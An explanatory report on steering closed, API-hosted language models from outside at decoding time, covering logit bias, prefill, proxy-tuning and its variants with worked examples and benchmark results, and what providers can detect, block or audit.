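# Steering a closed language model through its API: decoding-time methods and what providers can detect, block and audit

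## What does it mean to steer a hosted model from outside?

A large language model is a program that continues text. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of the weights can alter the model directly. For many commercial models, only one company, the provider, has a copy. It runs the model on its own computers and sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests and receive text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report on the outside assessment of AI companies, calls models that people can reach only in this way "closed-weight". "Hosted model" and "closed model" mean the same thing here.

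A developer, reseller or other intermediary often holds the account with the provider and writes the software that carries the reader's questions to the model and the answers back. Steering from outside means that this intermediary changes which text the reader gets without changing the model's weights, which stay on the provider's machines.

Most reasons for steering a hosted model from outside are ordinary. For example, a bank might use a hosted model to answer letters and need it to follow a style guide that requires "clients" instead of "customers", short paragraphs and no exclamation marks. The bank cannot retrain the model. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) list similar needs among organisations that use such models, including shorter reasoning, stricter output formats and better accuracy on small and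 confidential in-house data. The methods are the same when the third party has an aim that the provider or the reader would object to, which is why providers take an interest.

### How a language model writes

A model works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, give 32,000 tokens for the vocabulary of Meta's LLaMA models and about 100,000 for GPT-4. At each step the model reads the text so far and computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum:

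pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the vocabulary.

Suppose the bank's letter has reached "We thank our" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens, with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities in the third column below. The last two columns repeat the calculation after the bank adds 1.0 to the logit of "clients".

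| Token | Logit | Probability | Logit with bias | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| customers | 2.0 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| clients | 1.0 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| patrons | 0.0 | 0.09 | 0.0 | 0.06 |

The added number is a logit bias. A bias of 1.0 multiplies the odds of "clients" against any other token by e, about 2.72, and leaves the other two tokens in the same proportion to each other. A bias of 3.0 would have raised the probability of "clients" to 0.87. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for its chat API, describes a logit bias setting that accepts values from −100 to 100. OpenAI expects values between −1 and 1 to shift a token's likelihood, values near −100 to ban the token, and values near 100 to force it.

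Once the probabilities exist, something has to choose. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, takes the likeliest token every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so that the unbiased model would write "clients" in about one letter out of four. A setting called temperature divides all logits by a number before the softmax: at 0.5 "customers" rises from 0.67 to 0.87, and at 2 it falls to 0.51. The program then appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of logits for the next position. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of such procedures, write the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x as a product over its tokens:

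p(y | x) = Πₜ p(yₜ | y₍before t₎, x)

Every factor depends on all the tokens before it, so an outsider who changes one token also changes the probabilities of the tokens after it, without intervening again. After "We thank our clients", the model may well keep using "clients", because the word is now in its context.

Some APIs also report probabilities, usually as logarithms. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a guide for users of Google's Gemini models, Dong (2025) gives an example in which the model classifies a lukewarm restaurant review. The log probabilities (logprobs) are −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative", which correspond to probabilities of about 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004. Dong suggests ordinary uses for these figures, such as sending a case to a human when the top two are close.

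For steering, logprobs are almost as good as logits. A logprob is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token at that step. In the bank example the constant is 2.41, so the logprobs are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, exactly as far apart as the logits. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so an outsider who receives the logprobs of the whole vocabulary can run the same calculation as one who receives the logits. The practical limit is how many tokens the API reports logprobs for.

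### Four levels of access

The methods an outsider can use depend on what the API returns and what it accepts. From most to least:

| Access | What an outsider can do there |
|---|---|
| All logits | Recompute the full distribution at every step and choose the next token by any rule |
| A few logprobs, with logit bias | See the likeliest tokens, then raise, lower or choose among them |
| Text, with prefill | Write the start of the answer and have the model continue it |
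| Finished text only | Ask several times and keep the answer that suits best |

Much of the research assumes the top level of access. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced proxy-tuning, which takes the difference between the logits of a small tuned model and those of its untuned version, and adds it to a large model's logits. In its basic form, the method needs a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues, writing in the same year, treated an API that returns all logits as a teaching case because they knew of no production model that had one. Liu and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 2, whose weights are public, though they used only its output scores. Their experiments test the arithmetic fairly but don't establish that a customer of a closed model could do the same.

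At the second level, the outsider sees only a small part of the distribution. According to OpenAI's API reference, a caller can request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, from a vocabulary that may contain 100,000, but support for parameters differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. The logit bias can also be limited. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues reported that OpenAI accepted it for at most 300 tokens per request. They also listed a possible future API that accepts a logit bias but returns no logprobs. A caller could still make a token more or less likely, but would have to judge the effect from the generated text.

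Prefill works on text alone. The caller writes the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude’s response*, a documentation page for its Claude models, shows ordinary uses, such as an opening brace that makes the model skip its introduction and output structured data, or a character's name in brackets that keeps a long role-play in character. A steering program can use prefill to stop an answer, keep the useful part and request a new continuation. Callers can lose this access. In *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a forum post from June 2026, a user quoted the API error "This model does not support assistant message prefill."

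An outsider who receives only finished text can't control individual tokens but can still choose among outputs, and a provider can't prevent this while it still sells text. Welleck and colleagues distinguish token-level algorithms, which generally need logits or probabilities, from what they call meta-generation, where a larger program calls the model as a black box. Their example is a program that generates several solutions to a mathematics problem, checks them with a calculator and returns the most common answer. Best-of-n selection, in which a scorer ranks n answers and the program keeps the top one, is also meta-generation.

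Real APIs may not follow the ladder in order, since a provider can offer prefill and withhold logprobs, or the reverse. The ladder also doesn't match the usual vocabulary of black, grey and white boxes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses black-box for access to outputs alone, grey-box for limited access to internals such as log probabilities, and white-box for access that includes activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. But Liu and colleagues call a model black-box even when it reports scores for its whole vocabulary, and Cohen and colleagues use the word for a method that learns from token probabilities. A reader who sees "works on black-box models" in an abstract should check which of the four levels the experiment needed.

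### What separates it from prompting, fine-tuning and editing

Decoding-time steering changes which tokens or answers a model produces without changing its weights. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), an open-source toolkit from IBM Research, sorts all steering methods by where they intervene. Input control rewrites the prompt. Structural control changes the weights or architecture, and state control changes the model's internal values while it computes. Output control changes the decoding process by adjusting logits, restricting the permitted outputs or searching among candidates. Decoding-time steering is output control, and in this report the person applying it does not run the model.

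The bank would try prompting first. It could put its style guide into the instructions that accompany each request, and the model would probably follow most of it. A prompt can also include conditions ("write 'clients' unless the letter is about e-mail software"), which a fixed logit bias cannot, because it applies the same numbers in every sentence. But an instruction works only as far as the model follows it, whereas a logit bias, as Cohen and colleagues point out, acts on the probabilities directly and takes up no room in the context.

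Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on examples. With a closed model, the customer supplies the examples and the provider does the training, so the provider knows that the adaptation exists and keeps the resulting model. This option is becoming less available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records a notice of May 7, 2026 to users of its self-serve fine-tuning platform. A customer quoted the accompanying email in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's developer forum. According to the email, existing active customers can start training jobs only through January 6, 2027. Models already tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base models.

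Activation steering changes a model's internal values as it generates text. One technique in the IBM toolkit, contrastive activation addition, takes prompts with a desired and an undesired completion, measures the average difference between the model's internal values in the two cases, and adds a multiple of that difference during generation. Miehling and colleagues use it to make a Llama 2 chat model less likely to agree with whatever the user has just asserted. The technique requires access to the internal values of a particular layer, which none of the four levels of access provides. The term "inference-time steering" can be confusing, because *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark paper, uses it for interventions on activations, but logit methods also operate at inference time. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes a logit method that uses only the output scores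 and needs little more computation than a table lookup and an addition at each step.

Editing comes after the model has finished. The third party can replace "customers" with "clients" by search-and-replace, or have a small model rewrite the whole answer. The literature does not always separate editing from methods that act earlier. For example, *SDA* (2025), a paper on adjusting open models without training, classifies both refinement by small models and earlier methods as "inference-time alignment". The difference matters for tracing where a text came from, because an edited answer may contain sentences that the hosted model never produced, whereas in best-of-n selection the hosted model writes every word and the third party only chooses which answer the reader sees.

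Whether prefill counts as decoding-time steering depends on how it is used. A single prefill is close to prompting, since the caller only adds text that the model reads. But when an outside program uses prefill repeatedly, keeping one continuation and discarding others, it selects the output and is therefore doing decoding-time steering.

### Detecting, blocking and auditing

A provider that worries about outside steering has three separate jobs. Detecting means recognising from the traffic, while it arrives or soon after, that a program on the other side is steering the output. Blocking means making the steering impossible or more expensive: the provider can withdraw a parameter, refuse a request or close an account. Auditing means establishing afterwards whether somebody steered a particular text, and who. (*Frontier AI Auditing* uses the word differently, for outsiders who examine the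 safety practices of the AI companies themselves.)

A provider can detect, block or audit steering without doing the other two. Removing logit bias for everyone blocks a method without identifying anyone who uses it, and a provider that spots a suspicious account may choose to watch it instead of blocking it. The OpenAI reference includes a small example of this separation: callers can set content moderation to "score" or "block". Developers can also pass a stable identifier for each end user to help OpenAI find people who break its usage policies. Neither feature would reveal steering as such, because a steered answer can be harmless in content and come from a customer in good standing.

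Auditing depends on who holds the records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI systems after an incident, sorts investigators by the evidence they can reach. The model's owner typically has the weights and the training data. A company that deploys someone else's model has the serving logs, the prompts in use and the settings of the software around the model, while a regulator who arrives later may have only inputs and outputs. When a third party steers the model from outside, the provider can inspect its own model completely and still lack the decisive evidence, because the scorer, small model or rule that picked the answer ran on the third party's computer.

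## How can two small models steer a large one?

A logit bias could make the bank's letters use "clients", but a style guide covers more than one word, and nobody can set the right bias by hand for every token in every sentence. Proxy-tuning calculates these biases from two small models that the bank can run itself. The anti-expert is an ordinary open model, perhaps with 7 billion weights (7B), and the expert is a copy that the bank has trained further on letters that follow the guide. The difference between their logits is the correction for the large model.

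### The calculation at each token

Liu and colleagues compute the probabilities of the next token as

p(next token) = softmax(large + expert − anti-expert)

where each name stands for that model's logits. The program computes this sum for every token in the vocabulary, chooses one, and gives the extended text to all three models for the next step.

In the bank's letter the text has again reached "We thank our", and the large model's logits are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0 as before:

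| Token | Large model | Expert | Anti-expert | Offset | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| customers | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| clients | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0.74 |
| patrons | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.10 |

Applying softmax to the sums gives the probabilities in the last column. Without the offset, the probability was 0.67 for "customers" and 0.24 for "clients". The small models also take the context as input, so the offset is recalculated at every position, unlike a fixed bias. In a letter about e-mail software, for example, the two small models might give "clients" nearly the same score.

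Adding logits multiplies odds, so the same rule in terms of probabilities is

p(next token) ∝ p_large × p_expert / p_anti-expert

Two weak models can help a strong one because whatever the weak models have in common, including errors that tuning did not change, cancels out in the fraction and leaves only the effect of the tuning.

A strength setting, alpha (α), multiplies the offset before the program adds it:

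p(next token) = softmax(large + α × (expert − anti-expert))

With α at 0.5, the offsets shrink to −0.75 and +0.5, the sums become 1.25, 1.5 and 0.0, and the probabilities are 0.39 for "customers", 0.50 for "clients" and 0.11 for "patrons". With α at 2, "clients" rises to 0.94. With α at 0, the large model's own probabilities are unchanged. Liu and colleagues left α at 1 in their main experiments. In *Adaptive Weighted Proxy Tuning*, Azim, Rahman and Mohammed (2026) describe a variant for image captioning that replaces the constant with a dynamic weight. They report that its captions mention far fewer objects that are not in the picture.

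Proxy-tuning takes its equation from *DExperts* (2021), a paper by several of the same researchers on keeping generated text free of abuse. In that paper, the expert was a model of harmless text and the anti-expert was a model of toxic text. Proxy-tuning replaced them with the tuned and untuned versions of one model, so that the difference could represent any kind of tuning. Mitchell and colleagues published the same equation in parallel under the name emulated fine-tuning. According to Liu and colleagues, Mitchell's group used it mainly to separate what a model gains from more pretraining (its initial, general training on a huge body of text) from what it gains from instruction-tuning, and didn't measure the method on existing benchmarks. The equation suits that purpose because it can combine the pretraining of a 70B model with the tuning of a 7B model, which ordinary training doesn't do.

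The sum also equals expert + (large − anti-expert). In this grouping, the small tuned model provides the base prediction, and the term in parentheses adds the effect of the large model's extra size. The result is numerically identical, but this grouping makes the method's failures much easier to understand.

### The Llama 2 experiments of 2024

Meta released Llama 2 in sizes of 7B, 13B and 70B, each as an untuned base model and as a chat model trained further to follow instructions. To steer the 13B and 70B base models, Liu and colleagues used the 7B chat model as the expert and the 7B base model as the anti-expert. They used the existing 70B chat model as the benchmark for direct tuning. They report the "gap closed", the improvement from steering divided by the improvement from direct tuning. Newer models have long outperformed Llama 2, so only the relative scores matter here.

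The models took four tests. GSM consists of arithmetic word problems. AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended instructions, and GPT-4 judges whether each answer is better than one from an older OpenAI model. ToxiGen gives the model a list of hateful sentences, and a classifier checks whether the model's continuation is also hateful. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. The models answered them once as multiple choice and once in free form, and trained classifiers judged whether the free-form answers were both true and informative. The table gives percentages for the 70B model, and the last column is calculated from the others.

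| Test | 70B untuned | 7B chat alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, wins | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM, correct | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen, toxic (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, free answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

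Liu and colleagues report an average of 88% for the 70B model, though their printed scores work out to about 87%, and 91% for the 13B model. Later papers and summaries are likely to repeat the 88% figure, which needs some explanation.

The average combines a test where the steered model outscored the chat model with one where it got about halfway to the chat model's score. The 53% is the more relevant figure for someone who wants a hosted model to do better at mathematics.

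The baseline is also very low, because an untuned model continues text and often doesn't answer the question at all. In one GSM problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs, and she uses seven and sells the rest at $2 each. The untuned 13B model answered "$16", while the steered model worked through the steps and got the correct answer, $18. Much of the gap therefore consists of learning to respond like an assistant, which a 7B chat model can already do. By the same formula, the 7B chat model running alone would count as closing about 76% of the gap at 70B. Steering the 70B model with two small models adds about 11 percentage points to that.

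On the free-answer version of TruthfulQA, the steered model's answers were true 92.3% of the time, against 85.8% for the directly tuned model, and informative 92.8% of the time, against 93.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage knowledge from pretraining, while steering leaves it intact. That may be right, but the steered model did worse on the multiple-choice version of the same questions, scoring 59.2% against 68.3%. Some of the gain in truthfulness could also come from caution, since an answer that declines or hedges is rarely false. As Liu and colleagues raised α from 0.2 to 2.0, truthfulness kept rising, while informativeness peaked at 0.4 and then fell, perhaps because stronger tuning makes the model decline more questions.

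Their analysis of individual tokens partly supports this reading. On TruthfulQA, the tokens that gained most from steering occur in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "I cannot provide". In the GSM solutions, steering raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left-hand side of equations, where the model sets up the calculation, and by only 0.056 on the right-hand side, where there is a single correct result. Steering changed the most likely token at 13.5% to 24.6% of positions, depending on the test, and most often near the start of an answer. But steering only the first few tokens didn't work well, because the base model tended to fall back into endless repetition.

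An offset from a 7B pair reflects only what tuning changed in a 7B model, which may explain why GSM scores lagged. Accuracy improved a great deal when Liu and colleagues trained the 7B expert on GSM's own training problems. The steered 70B model then reached 53.9%, slightly more than Meta's 70B chat model, while training the 70B model directly on the same problems gave 67.9%. Over 99.7% of the steered answers put the final result after four hash marks, an unusual convention in the training data that only the expert had been trained on. In a similar experiment on trivia questions, the steered model scored 62.7%, against 63.1% for direct tuning.

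The method did worse on code. The expert was Code Llama 7B, which Meta made by training Llama 2 7B further on code.

| Test (at least one of ten attempts passes) | Code expert alone | 13B steered | 70B steered | 70B directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodexEval | 68.9 | 65.7 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| DS-1000 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

In three cases out of four, the small expert did better alone than when it was used to steer the large model, so a developer who owned the expert would have had no reason to steer anything with it. Steering did improve on the untuned large models, with the 13B model gaining 32 points on CodexEval. Liu and colleagues explain the result with the second grouping of the sum. The term large − anti-expert contains the contribution of additional general pretraining, which adds little to a model that already specialises in code.

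Steering also slows generation. When the three models took turns on the same hardware, the 70B combination took about 1.5 times as long as a single tuned model, and the 13B combination about 2.4 times. Running them in parallel removed most of the delay but needed three GPUs instead of one. Steering did save training time. Tuning a 7B expert on the trivia data took 30 hours, while tuning the 70B model took 459 hours on the same machines, even with LoRA, which reduces the work by training small added matrices and freezing the original weights. LoRA did give better results than steering at 70B, with 75.3% on the trivia questions. All these timings exclude network delays, because only a small trial on GPT-3.5 used a hosted model.

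### Training that ignores the large model

In proxy-tuning, the training program adjusts the expert's weights by comparing the expert's own answers with the correct ones, and the large model is not involved until training is over. *CPT* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this method trains one model but then uses a combination of three, so the expert may be trained to answer well alone rather than to improve the combined output.

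In their Llama 2 experiments, a 13B model steered by a 7B expert did no better on average than the expert alone, scoring 70.58% across six language tasks against the expert's 70.62%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, steering lowered the untuned 13B model's score from 53.9% to 50.2%.

Consistent Proxy Tuning (CPT) puts the large model into the training. For each example, the program computes

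expert + α × (large − anti-expert)

and measures the error of this combined prediction. It then adjusts the expert's weights and leaves the other two models frozen. It needs the large model's logits for this but not its weights.

Suppose the large model already gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.95. At the start of training, the expert and anti-expert are identical, so with α at 1 they cancel and the combined prediction is also 0.95. Under the usual training loss, the correction to the right answer's logit is proportional to one minus its probability, here 0.05. If the small model were trained alone and gave the right answer a probability of 0.5, the correction would be ten times as large. In CPT, most of the training signal therefore comes from questions that the large model gets wrong.

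In experiments by He and colleagues, CPT averaged 72.99% on the six tasks, compared with 76.49% for tuning the 13B model directly with LoRA. CPT beat both proxy-tuning and the small tuned model on all six, and scored 55.9% on ARC-Challenge. On eight image-classification datasets, with a different kind of model, it improved on proxy-tuning by a little over one point.

The symbol α means different things in the two formulas. In the formula of Liu and colleagues, it scales the effect of tuning, so setting it to 0 leaves only the large model. CPT uses it to scale the large model's contribution, so 0 leaves only the small expert. The two formulas agree only when α is 1. He and colleagues tried different values of α in training and in use, and accuracy was usually highest when the two were close. On ARC-Challenge, an expert trained at 0.2 and used at 2.0 scored 32.1%, compared with 57.2% when both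 values were 1.2.

### The cost of asking during training

CPT needs the large model's prediction for every training example. MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, has 392,702 examples, and each prediction requires a paid API call if the large model is hosted. In *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of calls to between 1% and 2% of that total by building a statistical stand-in for the large model.

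The third party first runs the untuned small model on the whole training set, on its own machine. A filter keeps an example only if both its input and the small model's output differ enough from those of every example kept so far. This leaves about 1% of the data. The program sends only these examples to the large model and records the logits it returns.

From the records it fits a Gaussian process, a standard method for estimating an unknown function from a few known points. For a new example x the estimate of each logit is

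k(x, X)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ s

Here s holds the recorded logits, k(x, X) measures how similar x is to each recorded example, K does the same among the recorded examples, and σ² allows for noise. In effect, the formula averages the recorded logits, giving more weight to examples similar to x. A Gaussian process also gives an uncertainty for each estimate. The expert then trains as in CPT, with the estimate in place of the large model. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the program calls the real model for that example. The stand-in is used only during training, so each new question from a user still requires the large model.

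A longer preprint of the same paper, *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025), gives results for four pairs of open models on 11 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with the small model's size or version in brackets.

| Large model (small model) | Large, untuned | Small, fully tuned | Proxy-tuning | CPT | Xie and colleagues | Large, fully tuned |
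|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B (7B) | 55.9 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 88.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 (v0.1) | 77.2 | 87.5 | 81.9 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3 14B (8B) | 84.9 | 90.8 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B (14B) | 79.3 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 94.1 |

The stand-in matches CPT or comes very close with 1.4% to 1.6% of the calls. Plain proxy-tuning scores below the small tuned model in all four families, and with Qwen3 it also scores below the untuned large model. The repaired version beats the small tuned model by 1.3 to 1.7 points in three families but scores below it with Mistral, where both models have 7 billion weights and the "large" one adds little. A third party would pay for a call to the large model on every question to gain a point or two.

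Those results come from tasks with plenty of training data, but Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison for Llama 2 with reduced training sets, mostly of a few hundred examples each. The fully tuned 7B model averaged 66.6%, plain proxy-tuning 72.5% and their own method 72.9%. With little data, a small model learns the form of a task but not much of its substance, and the large model makes up for some of this. Many organisations that want to adapt a hosted model have small datasets, so this result is probably more relevant to them. It also suggests that plain proxy-tuning, which dates from 2024, may do nearly as well as the improved method when data is limited.

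It is less certain how much the stand-in learns about the large model. For CoLA, a grammar test with 8,551 training sentences, Xie and colleagues built a stand-in from only two calls to the large model, and accuracy held up. They suggest that even a crude stand-in captures the general pattern of the large model's logits, and that its noise may keep the expert from fitting its data too closely. More calls didn't steadily improve results on the other tasks they examined. A sceptic could conclude that the large model's knowledge contributes little to the benefit during training, at least on tasks this simple.

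They also tried the method on Qwen-Plus, a closed model whose API returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens. Five were enough because the task was to answer yes or no. Training took 31 calls. With a tuned Qwen3 14B model as the expert, accuracy rose from 90.9% to 93.5%, a gain of seven questions on a 275-question test. The expert alone scored 92.4%, three questions fewer than the combination.

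### When the small models have learned different things

Proxy-tuning assumes that a correction to the small model also suits the large one. This can fail if the two learned different things in pretraining. Suppose the small model never learned the facts needed to answer a certain kind of question. Tuning then trains it to give the answer that is most often right, and the offset strongly favours that answer. The offset pushes the large model towards the same answer, even if the large model did learn the facts. Where the large model only weakly favours a different answer, the offset overrides it.

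*Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* (2026) reports that in such cases the combination can score worse than either model alone. CPT could in principle correct for this, since it includes the large model in training, but the paper considers phones and other devices that can reach the large model only after deployment. It instead uses a third, intermediate model to guide the small model's tuning. On language modelling, topic classification and question answering, this raised accuracy by up to 5% over plain proxy-tuning and lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to 6 points. Typical gains are presumably smaller.

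*KnowProxy* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) prompts the large model to write out relevant knowledge and reasoning, then trains the small model on that text. This method doesn't use the large model's probabilities, which the paper describes as often inaccessible or unstable.

### Reasoning models

Most of the tasks so far needed only a single token or a short answer. Since late 2024, developers have also trained models to reason at length before they answer. These models try an approach, check it and start again if it fails. It isn't obvious that adding logits one token at a time could transfer behavior that extends over thousands of tokens.

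*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ThinkLogit, which uses the proxy-tuning equation with a reasoning model as the expert. The large model was Qwen2.5-32B, which had not been trained in long reasoning. The expert, with 1.5 billion weights, had been trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and the anti-expert was the same model before that training. In one example, the large model was about to continue with "Now" or "We", but the offset made "Wait" the most likely next word, which led to a passage of self-correction.

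The researchers sampled eight answers to each question and averaged the scores. The last column shows results for a 32B model trained directly on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Benchmark | Large model alone | 1.5B expert alone | ThinkLogit | Directly trained 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 14.6 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 8.3 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
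| AMC 2023 (competition maths) | 57.2 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 44.7 | 47.5 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.9 | 28.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 48.3 | 36.2 | 54.1 | 75.4 |

ThinkLogit raised the large model's average score from 35.0 to 42.5, a relative gain of 21.5%, and closed 30% of the gap to the directly trained model. This is much less than the 88% reported in 2024, but the comparison is stricter because the starting model could already answer questions. The combination also beat the small expert on all six benchmarks, though its lead on AIME 2025 was negligible. Proxy-tuning had often failed to beat the small expert on classification tasks. On science and programming, the expert was much weaker than the large model, but the combination still beat both.

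Longer answers alone did not explain ThinkLogit's gain. Zhang and colleagues compared it with two other ways of producing longer reasoning without training. One inserts a word such as "Wait" whenever the model tries to stop, and the other puts a worked example in the prompt. Both produced more text but were generally less accurate than ThinkLogit, and forcing the model to continue often made it repeat the same conclusion over and over.

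They also adapted the expert to the large model. They trained it on 10,000 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, in which one model was right and the other wrong, to favour the correct answer whichever model had written it. This resembles CPT in that the expert learns when to change the large model's output and when not to. The overall gain rose from 21.5% to 24.2%. Mathematics and science scores improved slightly on average, while the programming score fell from 54.1 to 52.4, probably because all the training pairs were mathematical.

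Another experiment steered the directly trained 32B model from the last column, which already reasoned at length. The expert was a 1.5B reasoning model with additional reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its answers turn out correct. Steering raised the score on AIME 2024 from 45.8 to 47.5 and on AIME 2025 from 35.0 to 37.9. These small gains seem a better guide than the 21.5% to what a third party could expect, because hosted flagship models have usually had this kind of training already.

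### Why the vocabularies have to match

Adding the logits only makes sense if all three models use the same tokens, though the models don't need to come from the same family. Suppose the large model has a single token for "clients" and none for "cli", while the small models write the word as "cli" followed by "ents". The small models then have no logit for "clients", and the large model has no logit to which their offset for "cli" can be added.

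Liu and colleagues note that companies often publish the program that divides text into tokens even when they keep the model closed, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A third party could then look for a small model with the same vocabulary or train one.

The alternative is to translate between vocabularies. Zhang and colleagues match each token, once and in advance, to the token in the other vocabulary whose spelling differs by the fewest edits. With this mapping, the 1.5B Qwen expert improved three large models from other families (Llama, OLMo and EXAONE) on a set of 500 mathematics problems. EXAONE gained the most, 25.9 percentage points. Any such mapping is rough because some tokens have no close counterpart, and this may affect mathematics less than it would affect the bank's letters.

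In 2025 Hayase and colleagues proposed a more exact approach, which combines models byte by byte. Whatever vocabulary a model uses, its text is a sequence of bytes, each with one of 256 values, and adding token probabilities together gives byte probabilities. If one model gives "clients" a probability of 0.3, "cli" 0.1 and "customers" 0.6 after "We thank our", the next letter is certain to be "c", followed by "l" with probability 0.4 or "u" with probability 0.6. A second model with different tokens might give "cl" and "cu" 0.5 each. We can compare the two models' probabilities for "l" and "u" directly, so the expert's offset works on letters as it did on tokens.

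Converting token probabilities to byte probabilities takes extra work, because in the middle of a word the program has to track every token that could still be in progress and what might follow it. The conversion also needs more data from the API. An exact byte probability is a sum over all the tokens that begin with that byte, and a list of the 20 most likely tokens leaves some of them out.

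## Can a single adapter or a fixed bias do the same?

Proxy-tuning runs two extra models for every token. A third party might prefer to run one, or to run none and send the provider a fixed list of biases. An exact formula for the ideal correction makes it easier to judge what these simpler versions lose.

### The ideal correction

Let the reward r be a number that scores a finished answer. A program that pursues reward alone can settle on one odd text that happens to score well, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

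average reward − τ × KL(steered ‖ original)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(steered probability / original probability) over the answers that the steered model writes. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise, and τ (tau) sets the price of disagreement. Developers have long used this objective to train models on human preferences, and Cohen and colleagues start from it too. The best possible steered model is

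steered(answer) = original(answer) × exp(r/τ) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. For any steered model, the objective equals τ log Z minus τ times the KL divergence between that model and this solution. The first term is fixed, and the second costs nothing only when the two are the same.

The formula describes whole answers, but a decoding program has to choose tokens. Adding up all the answers that share a beginning gives a rule for the next token:

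steered(token) ∝ original(token) × Z(token)

The ideal correction to each token's logit is log Z(token), where Z(token) is the average of exp(r/τ) over the answers the original model would write after that token.

Suppose a reviewer at the bank approves or rejects finished letters, with a reward of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. After "We thank our", the reviewer would approve 20% of the letters that continue with "customers", 70% of those with "clients" and 10% of those with "patrons". With τ at 0.5, an approved letter has a weight of e² = 7.39 and a rejected one a weight of 1.

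| Token | Original probability | Approved | Z(token) | log Z | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| customers | 0.67 | 20% | 2.28 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| clients | 0.24 | 70% | 5.47 | 1.70 | 0.45 |
| patrons | 0.09 | 10% | 1.64 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

Lowering τ to 0.1 moves the probabilities to 0.42, 0.55 and 0.03, and lowering it further hardly changes them. At such low values, the steered model writes what the original model would have written if every rejected letter had been discarded.

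### What the small models in proxy-tuning estimate

The same formula applies to a small model. If training starts from the anti-expert and pursues this objective to the end, it produces an expert with

expert(token) ∝ anti-expert(token) × Z_small(token)

Taking logarithms shows that the expert's logit minus the anti-expert's is log Z_small(token) plus a constant, which softmax ignores. Proxy-tuning therefore uses the small model's log Z in place of the large model's. In the earlier example, the offsets were +1.0 for "clients" and −1.5 for "customers". On this reading, Z_small is e^2.5, or about 12, times as large for "clients" as for "customers".

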